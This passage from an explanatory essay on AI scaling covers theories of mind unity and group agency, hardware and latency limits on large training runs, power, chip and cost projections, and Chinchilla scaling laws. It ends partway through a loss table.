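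Sandberg conjectures that a much larger mind could add more levels of the same kind. The top level would be very slow, but this would matter little if the lower levels did most of the work. That is plausible for work that divides neatly, such as controlling many separate machines. It is less plausible for a problem in which a distant fact might overturn a local conclusion, because the local circuits would have to wait for that fact or risk error.

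He also imagined such a mind, a computer called Zeus, as a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, close to the size at which he estimates that diamond would collapse under its own weight. It contains 5 × 10^37 processing units, each about 0.3 millimetres wide. Only about one link in a hundred goes to a distant unit, but those long links take up some 2,200 times as much space as the units. All the processing therefore fits into a surface layer 1,350 metres thick, and the rest of the ball is wiring. Larger primate brains also have a greater share of wiring, in the form of white matter, though the effect is milder.

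For the units in Zeus, S is about 40 billion. Neurons in the human brain are a few hundred times faster than the whole mind, so the brain is weak evidence that a hierarchy could bridge a gap of billions. Zeus might be more like a civilisation than a person.

### How much room is left?

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, measures progress in "effective compute", which treats making software ten times more efficient as equivalent to having ten times as much hardware. It estimates that software could improve by about 12 factors of ten and chip technology by about 6. Producing more chips could add about 5 more factors of ten using energy collected on Earth, or 14 using the sun's entire output, bringing the total to about 23 or 32.

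The software figure starts from human learning. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, it performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years. Forethought assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-6, which did not yet exist, with 10^29 FLOP. If the model were about as capable as a person, it would have used 100,000 times as much computation to learn, so better software could reduce the computation needed by five factors of ten. Forethought then added between four and ten more factors of ten, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution did not find the best possible brain. The total is 9 to 15 factors of ten, with a midpoint of 12.

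This is the weakest part of the estimate. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and very probably used much less than 10^29 FLOP, since Colossus 2 would need about two years at full speed to perform that many. If the true figure were 10^27, the first five factors of ten would become three. Carlsmith's range for the brain moves the result by another two factors of ten in either direction. A child also starts with a brain shaped by evolution, and nobody knows how much training that replaces. The additional four to ten factors of ten are a judgement about how far brains fall short of the best possible learner, which no experiment has come close to testing.

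The chip figure rests on firmer physics. Forethought takes Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit, assumes that each FLOP erases 10 bits, and gets a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, against about 10^13 for current chips. Ten bits is roughly how much more information goes into an 8-bit multiplication than comes out. But a standard multiplier circuit forms 64 one-bit products and adds them, discarding intermediate results, so a hundred or more erasures is a better guess for an ordinary chip.

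Ordinary chips also can't work reliably at Landauer's minimum. The chance that heat flips a bit falls exponentially as the energy barrier holding the bit in place rises. Keeping that chance below one in 10^20 requires a barrier of about 46 kT, some 66 times the minimum, and a conventional circuit loses that energy each time it switches. Together the two corrections shrink the possible improvement by a factor of about a thousand, so ordinary chips could still become a few thousand times more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that the present kind of chip could become about 200 times more efficient, a figure Forethought also cites. Going much further would probably need reversible computing, which could in principle exceed Forethought's ceiling too.

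For chip production, Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, that this share could rise a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply 3,000-fold. Collecting all the sun's light would multiply that by another billion. These are limits on supply and leave out cost, politics and construction time. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before physical limits do.

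One mind might not be able to use all 32 factors of ten, even if they were available. A swarm of computers around the sun at the Earth's distance would have a radius of 150 million kilometres, and Sandberg calculates an average delay of 660 seconds between its distant parts. To act as a unit at every step, the swarm could take only one step about every 17 minutes. The same hardware could run an immense number of separate fast minds, and Forethought's measure doesn't distinguish these from a single slow one.

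### What makes linked parts one mind?

Any very large and fast system will consist of parts that work separately much of the time. To form one mind, those parts need to affect one another's thinking, which takes bandwidth and perhaps some shared memory and goals. Short delays alone aren't enough, since two computers side by side can run unrelated programs.

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) discuss how engineers might join human minds by linking their brains. Their model is the corpus callosum, the bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. When surgeons cut it to treat severe epilepsy, each half can end up with its own knowledge, preferences and attention. Joining two brains might reverse the process. Sotala and Valpola guess that this would take at least millions of connections, whereas a well-known implant of the time had 96 electrodes.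 Their comparison with split brains is less secure than they make it sound, because researchers still disagree about whether a patient with a divided brain has two conscious minds or one mind with divided perception.

Computer links surpassed the bandwidth of the corpus callosum long ago. If each of its fibres fires up to ten times a second and each signal carries about one bit, the corpus callosum carries at most 2.5 gigabits per second. A single 400-gigabit network link, a common type in AI data centres, carries 160 times as much. But the servers at either end may be answering different customers and exchanging nothing of interest, so a high-capacity link may be necessary for a single mind but is not sufficient.

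How the parts use the link matters more. Sotala and Valpola describe a theory of attention in which different areas of the brain compete over what to represent. Signals from neighbouring areas influence the outcome, until most of the brain is representing the same object or event. An artificial extension of the brain would join the mind if it could change the outcome of this competition and the brain could do the same to the competition inside the extension. Once connected, each side would still have to learn what the other's signals meant, which would probably take months or years.

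They also give an example that works as a test. Suppose a pattern in economics resembles one in physics, and only someone who knows both subjects deeply would notice. An economist and a physicist could talk for years without finding the resemblance, because neither knows which parts of their knowledge the other needs. If their minds were joined, the physicist's knowledge could influence the economist's thinking without anyone first deciding to mention it. A single neural network spread over several chips passes this test, because the chips exchange intermediate results automatically. AI agents that message each other mostly fail it, because the sender has to judge what is relevant.

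Copies of a language model have the same parameters even with no link between them, but they don't share what they learn in conversation. Sotala and Valpola imagine a closer arrangement, in which several streams of attention share one store of memories, so each can use what the others have learned. Current AI systems can approximate this with shared files, although an agent still has to look in the right file.

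One set of chips can also serve many conversations at once. Shiller (2025) points out in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors of a GPU cluster?* that operators often interweave the calculations for different chats. If the calculation for one chat could produce a conscious mind when run alone, the interwoven calculations might produce many minds or at most one. Shiller considers both positions coherent and sees no clear way to decide between them.

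Shared goals can also unite minds, though more loosely. *Coalescing Minds* suggests that merging could stop members of a group from leaving the work to others, because each member would come to share the group's aims. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* considers software copies of human brains and argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. These copies could act in close unity while thinking separately. Goals that seem shared may also turn out to differ. Sotala and Valpola give the example of two communists who merge their minds, study the subject further, and discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist.

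The common cases score differently on each count:

| System | How the parts communicate | What memory they share | What goals they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves of a brain | 200 to 250 million nerve fibres | Nearly all, through the fibres | Nearly all |
| One AI model on several chips | Constant exchange of intermediate results | Each chip uses the others' parameters indirectly | One output, so no separate goals |
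| Copies of a model in separate chats | Not at all | Parameters, but not conversations | The same training, different instructions |
| AI agents on one task | Messages and files | Parameters if they are copies, and shared files | The task |
| A company | Speech and documents | Written records | Some, with rivalries |

### Courts, companies and strikers

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a group of people can be an agent. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List says an agent must represent how things are, represent how it would like them to be, and be able to act on the second in light of the first. Companies and states qualify, in his view, because economists and political scientists can't explain their behaviour well without treating them as agents. Workers on strike don't qualify, even though they share an aim and act together, because their individual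 decisions explain what happens. He regards group agents as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social "hardware".

Philip Pettit, who developed this theory with List, used a legal puzzle in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) to show how a group's view can differ from its members' views. Three judges must decide whether to grant a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. Judge A finds that the evidence was inadmissible but the confession was not forced. Judge B finds the reverse, and judge C rejects both grounds. A and B therefore favour a retrial, for different reasons, yet the court rejects each ground by two votes to one.

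If the judges vote on both the grounds for a retrial and the retrial itself, the court contradicts itself. It can stay consistent by voting only on the grounds and accepting what follows, but then it refuses a retrial that all but one of its judges support. A composite AI system that settles each question by a majority vote among its agents can contradict itself in the same way, so it also needs a procedure to keep its judgments consistent.

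Critics reply that members can manipulate such procedures. If A wants a retrial and knows that the court will vote only on the grounds, A can vote insincerely that the confession was forced. B's vote completes the majority, and the court grants the retrial. An observer who treats the court as a single agent will look for the court's reasons and miss the real explanation, which is A's strategy. The objection is strong where members have their own aims. It has less force against a group of AI agents with the same parameters and instructions, though agents with different tasks or developers might well behave like A. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how individuals align their intentions.

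People sometimes compare large companies with superintelligences because a company can design and build an airliner, which no single person can do. The comparison works fairly well for agency, and List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' model of a rational agent better than any human does. It works less well for thought, because an idea that combines two employees' expertise has to wait until one has learned enough from the other through speech or writing. A company therefore gets more done than its staff could separately, but it doesn't think faster than they do. Artificial minds could be joined much more closely, although agents that communicate only in ordinary text lose most of that advantage.

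### Is unity a matter of degree?

Most of this evidence fits Good's remark that whether there is one machine or several might be a matter of definition. Delay, bandwidth and shared memory can all vary smoothly. Sotala and Valpola allow for every degree of merging, from an occasional exchange of information to complete integration, and adding one more fibre between two brains would surely not suddenly turn two minds into one. On this view, there is no exact number of minds in a data centre, just as there is no exact number of hills in a range.

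One difficulty with treating unity as a matter of degree is that there is no single scale for it. Copies of an AI in separate chats have almost everything in common but no contact, while a company's employees are in constant contact but have different memories and partly different aims, so neither group is simply more unified than the other. Someone who thinks unity comes in degrees can accept this and say that a system is unified for some purposes and not for others. For example, a composite system might be one agent when it carries out a plan and many when it has to notice an unexpected connection.

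A deeper objection concerns consciousness. Many people find it hard to imagine that an experience could belong to one and a half subjects, or that it could be partly true that two pains occur in the same mind. If they are right, any system has an exact number of conscious minds, even if nobody can discover it. Shiller's problem is of this kind, and measuring bandwidth won't solve it. The objection doesn't affect questions about ability, because what a system can do depends on how its parts exchange information, whatever the number of subjects.

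Legal questions often require a whole number of minds too. Sotala and Valpola ask whether a merged mind must keep the promises its members made earlier, and who owes what if it signs a contract and then splits. Courts already face a version of this problem with companies. List gives the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry blamed sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List proposes holding the company itself responsible as well as its members, for example by taking its assets or its permission to operate. A court can do that without deciding whether the company has a mind.

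## How far can today's AI hardware be enlarged?

The largest machines in AI are the clusters of chips that developers use to train models. A finished model fits on far fewer chips. One with 15 trillion parameters would fit in the memory of about 375 H100s at two bytes per parameter, but training it within three months would take millions. Those chips have to stay synchronized, so the delays that limit any large, fast machine in principle already affect how engineers build a cluster.

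### Splitting one training run among many chips

Training proceeds in steps, and the cluster has to finish updating the parameters for one batch of text before it starts the next. Most of the arithmetic is multiplying matrices, large grids of numbers that hold the parameters and the text being processed. Engineers can divide this work among the chips in four ways, all of which require the chips to exchange data.

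In data parallelism, each group of chips runs an identical copy of the model on its own share of the batch, and the copies pool what they learn. For a model with N parameters, each group has to receive about 2N numbers per step, however many groups there are. Adding groups therefore reduces the arithmetic each one does per step but not the data it has to receive.

Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips, and each chip passes its results to the next. The chips exchange little data, but the later ones are idle at the start of a step. If a batch is split into m pieces and passes through P stages, the simplest schedule leaves each chip idle for a fraction (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m) of the time. With eight stages, that is 47 per cent for eight pieces and 11 per cent for 56. Newer schedules fill nearly all the idle time with calculations that can be postponed because no other chip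 is waiting for them.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices across chips. The chips have to combine partial sums after every one or two multiplications, so engineers keep them close together on the fastest links. Expert parallelism works only for sparse models, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and each token (a word or part of one) passes through only a few of them. Different chips hold different experts, so tokens have to travel between chips in every layer.

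Large training runs combine several methods of splitting the work among chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, whose developers split the data 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices 8 ways, and so used 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. Doubling all three splits would use eight times as many chips, while the traffic from each method would at most roughly double. Getting the same increase by splitting only the data further would multiply that method's traffic by eight.

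### Where efficiency starts to fall

Testing how far today's AI hardware can be enlarged would take millions of chips, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) used a simulator in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*. It searches for the best way to split a training run across chips, and they used it to estimate how large a run could finish in three months on H100s. Their best guess was that efficiency starts to fall at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and that no run above about 2 × 10^31 FLOP could finish in time with any number of chips.

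Efficiency falls because the work is split into pieces that are too small. Multiplying two d×d matrices takes about 2d³ FLOP but moves only about 3d² numbers in and out of memory, so a chip does less arithmetic per number moved as d gets smaller. An H100 working at 8-bit precision needs blocks about 900 numbers wide to keep its arithmetic units fully used. With blocks half that width, it spends about half its time waiting for memory.

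The blocks shrink in larger runs because of the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 finding that training uses computation most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter. A model ten times as large therefore needs ten times as much text and a hundred times as much arithmetic, so training it in the same time takes a hundred times as many chips. But if the batch size stays the same, each step contains only ten times as much arithmetic, so each chip does a tenth as much work per step.

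### The latency wall

The upper limit comes from delay alone. A model with L layers needs about 4L matrix multiplications in sequence for each step, two per layer on the way forward and two on the way back. If each takes at least t seconds, including the time for chips to exchange results, a step takes at least 4Lt seconds. Training on 20N tokens in batches of B tokens takes 20N/B steps. To finish within a time T, the run must satisfy

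4Lt × 20N/B ≤ T, or N ≤ TB/(80Lt).

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed 100 layers, batches of 4 million tokens, a delay of 9 microseconds and a three-month training run. Under these assumptions, each training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, and the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. With 20 tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters needs about 120N² FLOP, which is about 2 × 10^31 FLOP for the largest model.

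A developer short of bandwidth can buy more chips and accept that they will often be idle, but extra chips don't make a signal arrive sooner. The limit set by signal delay is very sensitive to the assumptions, because the largest possible run grows with the square of TB/Lt. Doubling the length of the run raises the limit fourfold, and making the batch ten times larger raises it a hundredfold.

Batches can't grow indefinitely. Each one is a sample of text used to estimate which way to shift the parameters, and beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, more text barely improves the estimate. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected this size to grow with the cube root of the number of parameters, and the number of layers to grow at nearly the same rate, so that the two effects would cancel out. They had little evidence for either rule. They inferred the rule for layers from models that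 other researchers had trained for another purpose, without testing whether wider, shallower models would do as well.

The point at which efficiency falls depends heavily on the rule for how batch size grows. A rule from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, under which batches grow faster, moves that point from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which the two researchers considered rather optimistic. With a third rule, from a paper that came out days before theirs, Epoch AI got 3 × 10^30. Better hardware would help less than DeepSeek's rule. Even if engineers cut every delay tenfold and linked all the chips as fast as the eight inside one server, efficiency would fall at about 5 × 10^31 FLOP.

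### What has happened since 2024

Developers have since used much larger batches than the 4 million tokens in the calculation. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of up to 63 million tokens. A batch that size would raise the latency wall about 250-fold for a model that used all its parameters for every token. V3 is sparse, with about 18 times as many parameters as it uses for any one token. The formula divides the result by that ratio, so the wall would rise about 14-fold, to roughly 3 × 10^32 FLOP.

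The networks have changed too. The 2024 simulation put eight chips in each fast-linked server, but Nvidia now sells racks that link 72. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that fast links between servers could raise the efficient limit to about 10^30 FLOP, so the newer racks probably raise it part of the way there.

Meta has tested part of the theory. It trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 across several. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that these larger jobs ran steadily and kept the chips busy. Meta keeps tensor and expert parallelism within one zone of a building, splits layers between zones, and splits only the training data between buildings. Only 11.3 per cent of the traffic crosses between buildings.

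In Meta's measurements, 99 per cent of messages arrived within 40 microseconds inside a building and within 85 microseconds between buildings. The slowest messages matter because a synchronised step has to wait for them, and a delay of 40 microseconds instead of 9 would lower the latency wall about 20-fold. Today's runs avoid most of this delay by keeping the most frequent exchanges on short links, but a run near the wall would have to split its matrices so finely that many of those exchanges would cross the wider network.

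The efficient limit is probably well above 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Larger batches raise it the most, and developers have already used them, although in runs thousands of times smaller than the limit.

### When would runs get that large?

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, still has the largest training run of known size. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer models may well have used more, but their developers rarely publish enough information to tell.

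Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs would grow from Grok 4's size to 2 × 10^28 FLOP in about 2.3 years (log 40/log 5), by late 2027, and to 2 × 10^31 FLOP in about 6.6 years (log 40,000/log 5), by early 2032. Epoch's range of fourfold to sixfold annual growth gives 2.1 to 2.7 years for the first size and 5.9 to 7.6 years for the second.

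The next table shows what such runs would require if they lasted three months and used 8-bit arithmetic, and if the chips achieved 30 per cent of the 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second that an H100 can do in that format. Power is for the computing equipment alone, at the efficiency Epoch expects of Meta's Hyperion site in 2029. The cost is based on a rental price of $3.50 per H100 per hour, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph quoted in 2024.

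| Size of run (FLOP) | H100-equivalents | Power | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 110,000 | 40 megawatts | $0.8 billion |
| 5 × 10^27 (trend for the end of 2026) | 1.1 million | 420 megawatts | $8 billion |
| 2 × 10^28 (efficiency falls) | 4.2 million | 1.7 gigawatts | $32 billion |
| 2 × 10^29 | 42 million | 17 gigawatts | $320 billion |
| 2 × 10^31 (latency wall) | 4.2 billion | 1,700 gigawatts | $32 trillion |

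A run at the original latency wall would use more than three times the average US electricity output in 2023 (477 gigawatts). It would also need most of the world's AI chips, even if sales kept growing at their present rate until 2032. The figures in the last row are too low, because efficiency would have fallen far below 30 per cent by that point. Limits on power, chips and money will almost certainly stop developers long before latency does.

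### Power and the largest sites

Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, still has the most computing capacity of any known site but no longer uses the most power. The November update of Epoch AI's ranking puts it at 946 megawatts, behind the 1,037 megawatts of the Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. On the table's assumptions, the 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 could together perform about 7 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists four companies that use the site, so no single run is likely to get all of its capacity.

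Meta's Hyperion, under construction in Louisiana, should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 5.24 million at the end of 2029, with 2,064 megawatts of computing equipment and a capital cost of $78.2 billion. The whole site could then perform about 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP in three months, just past the point where efficiency starts to fall in the 2024 calculation.

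Meta plans to expand its north Louisiana campus to 5 gigawatts (Louisiana Economic Development, *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*). A data centre costs about $12 million per megawatt to build without its chips, or $60 billion for 5 gigawatts, so Meta's commitment of more than $50 billion probably leaves out most of the chips. Meta will also pay for ten gas-fired power plants with a total capacity of 7.5 gigawatts, equal to more than 30 per cent of the Louisiana grid's current capacity (Fortune, 2026).

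Developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. Connecting it to the grid can take longer, since requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. Some companies therefore start with their own gas turbines, but generating several gigawatts this way would require a major pipeline.

The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. That is growth of about 3.3 times a year, while the computing used in the largest training runs grows five times a year. If both trends continue, developers will have to train for longer, get more out of each chip or use several sites at once.

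### Chips, data, time and money

In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and estimated how large a run each resource would allow. Most of those estimates still look reasonable.

| Resource | Forecast for 2030 | Largest run allowed (FLOP) | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 1 gigawatt now, 2 expected at Hyperion by the end of 2029 |
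| Power across US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts in all at the end of 2025 |
| Chips for one run | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025 |
| Training data | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | Over 30 trillion used for Llama 4 Behemoth |
| Latency | Delays much as in 2024 | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | Larger batches have probably raised the limit |

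The forecast allowed for runs of up to about nine months. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP lasting 300 days would need about 13 million H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts, which is two and a half times what Epoch expects at Hyperion in 2029. One company could plausibly assemble that across several sites. If the trend of fivefold growth each year continues, the run would come in early 2029, so the forecast doesn't look wildly optimistic or already out of date.

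Chip production is growing more slowly than training runs. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so training runs that grow fivefold a year take up twice as large a share of new chips each year. In 2024, manufacturers were short of high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. Even so, training clusters usually have enough memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that a cluster large enough to train a huge model quickly has far more memory than it needs to hold the model.

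If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world will have bought about 800 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. Epoch thought one developer might devote 100 million to a training run, which would be an eighth of that total. But four more years of such growth is a lot to assume.

Text may run short sooner. Under the Chinchilla law, a training run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP should use about 260 trillion tokens, while the indexed web contains some 500 trillion words, many of little use. Developers can repeat good text, add images and video, or have models write new material. They can also put more computing into trial-and-error training, in which the model learns from its own successful attempts.

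Developers have also been training each model for longer. According to Epoch AI, this accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It can't continue for many more years. Training runs rarely exceed six months, because newer chips and methods would make the model obsolete before it was finished. If runs stop getting longer after 2027, developers will need even more chips to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

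The computing used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, while performance per dollar improves by 49 per cent, so the cost of these runs grows about 3.5 times a year. Rental prices don't always fall as performance per dollar improves. In 2026 the hourly price of a given chip rose by about 30 per cent because demand exceeded supply.

The richest developers could conceivably pay for a $32 billion run. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. These budgets also have to pay for research and for serving customers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how labs spend heavily on smaller experiments to find a good training method before they commit to a long run. A developer that expects to gain more from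 better methods than from size may choose not to build the largest model it could.

### Running out of other people's chips

The leading developers have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Even with xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta, the total was probably below half. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, social media recommendation systems and other uses.

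OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. In an example from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of world capacity, and their capacity and the world's keep growing at those rates. The two companies' share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. Growth in world capacity has since slowed to 2.6 times a year, and at that rate the companies would reach 80 per cent in a little over three years. They might do so by outbidding other users for capacity or by renting it from them, as Anthropic did when it took over all of xAI's first Colossus site.

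After that they could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. For them to keep quadrupling their computing, the whole industry would have to quadruple its computing too, and annual investment would have to more than double every year even as chips improved. Investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. If it started from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

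Progress would continue without such a boom, because constant spending would still add chips every year, newer chips would be better, and a lab could move some of its computing from research or customers to a single large run. But a lab could make that move only once or twice, and the fivefold annual growth that the 2027 and 2032 dates depend on would probably stop around the end of the decade.

### Training across several sites

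If no single place can supply enough power, a developer can spread a training run over several sites. SemiAnalysis reports that Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra across multiple data centres. Nvidia has trained a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Its engineers cut the messages between sites into chunks and sent them while the chips were calculating, which the company says hid much of the delay.

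Epoch AI modelled a much larger hypothetical case, with data centres beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States. The sites would have a combined 10 gigawatts of power, and 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre would connect them. Each site would hold a full copy of the model and process part of every batch. The model would be sparse, using 4 trillion of its 72 trillion parameters for each token. Training it on 2,000 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP and 100 days.

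With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, each training step would last 4.8 seconds. Signals take 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and sending the updates for all 72 trillion parameters at 6 million gigabits per second takes about another 200 milliseconds. Even if all calculation paused during this time, training would take less than 5 per cent longer. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

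The batch size is again the weak point. Epoch extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from much smaller experiments, and it is 17 times as large as DeepSeek's largest batch, which was 63 million tokens. With batches of DeepSeek's size, each step would last only 0.27 seconds, and the exchange between sites would make the run about 80 per cent longer unless it overlapped with the calculation. More fibre would help, but signal travel time would still add about 9 per cent. Epoch also assumed that engineers had already solved the problem Erdil and Schneider-Joseph studied, of keeping the chips within each site in step.

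How much the distance between sites slows training depends on how engineers arrange the work. Li and colleagues built a test network with up to 500 kilometres of fibre on spools and combined its results with simulations. Their software for choosing the arrangement made training up to 65 per cent faster than it was with Meta's existing setup. They expect future training runs to use sites more than 200 kilometres apart, because no single location can power hundreds of thousands of chips working in step.

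Companies still prefer a single large campus because it needs only one set of permits, has fewer links that can fail, and will suit any future training method that requires more communication. Epoch expects companies to fill sites of up to about a gigawatt first, and to link several sites when they need more than 10 gigawatts.

### Training over the internet

Ordinary internet connections are far slower than dedicated fibre. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training a model of DeepSeek V3's size by simple data parallelism would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

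Researchers get round this by communicating less often. In Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, each computer trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the copies combine what they have learned. This cuts the traffic by up to 500-fold, but the copies drift apart, and the final model is slightly worse than one trained the ordinary way. This disadvantage grows with the number of participants. Going from one participant to eight has the same effect as dividing the computing by 1.5, and Epoch's rough extrapolation suggests that 10,000 participants would need six times as much computing as a single data centre to reach the same performance.

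The company Prime Intellect used the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. Its computers alternated between calculating for about 38 minutes and exchanging results for 7, so they were calculating 84 per cent of the time. The run used 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 8,000 times less than Grok 4 used. Learning by trial and error is easier to spread out, because computers can generate attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model and send back only the results. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect collected attempts from more than 800 machines.

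The largest training runs carried out over the internet have grown about 20 times a year since 2020. At the end of 2025 they were about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs. If both kept growing at their current rates, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts that volunteers and small companies could gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Sustained for 100 days, that would be enough to train a model of about GPT-4's size, but Colossus 2 could do the same work in under a day.

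## Does more computing make an AI system more capable?

A training run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would cost about $32 billion, so a developer wants to know beforehand how capable the model will be. Since 2020, researchers have had formulas that estimate fairly well how accurately a bigger model will predict the next token. Predicting what the model will be able to do with that accuracy is much harder. Much of the progress since 2024 has also come from uses of computing that the formulas don't cover.

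### The scaling laws

The formulas predict a number called the loss. For each token in a text, the model gave some probability to the token that came next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of 0, and one that gave every correct token a probability of 14 per cent would have a loss of about 1.97.

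Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a power law as model size, training text or computing increases. Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by about the same percentage, and some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's width and depth made little difference. Kaplan's team advised developers to put most of any extra computing into model size. For ten times the computing, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text.

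Developers largely followed the paper's advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet each trained on only about 300 billion tokens, about one or two tokens per parameter.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that developers had been training large models on too little text for their size. The team trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one experiment, they set nine computing budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. Every budget had a best size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones were trained on too little text. As the budget grew, the best size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate, so a developer who doubles one should double the other.

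"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" traces part of the disagreement to the schedule Kaplan's team used in training. Developers adjust a model's parameters in smaller steps as training goes on, and a model does best if the steps finish shrinking when the training text runs out. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every model, which made short training runs look worse than they had to be. Many of the team's models were also very small.

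To test the new rule, the DeepMind group trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same amount of computing as Gopher, a model four times larger, and did better on a wide range of tests.

### What a hundred times the computing buys

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set the size of these two penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The team estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B =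 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For Chinchilla, with N = 7 × 10^10 and D = 1.4 × 10^12, the penalty for size is 0.083 and the penalty for text is 0.163. Adding these to 1.69 gives a loss of 1.94. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the penalties would fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss to 1.81. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so this 6 per cent improvement would need a hundred times as much computing. However, more computing can reduce only the two penalties, and it would halve their total.

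The constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 of the training runs from the position and colour of the dots on a published chart. The original constants fitted these results badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the DeepMind group's fitting software had stopped too early. They also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which imply about 20.

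| Change from Chinchilla | Computing | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 times the parameters | 10× | 1.89 | 1.93 |
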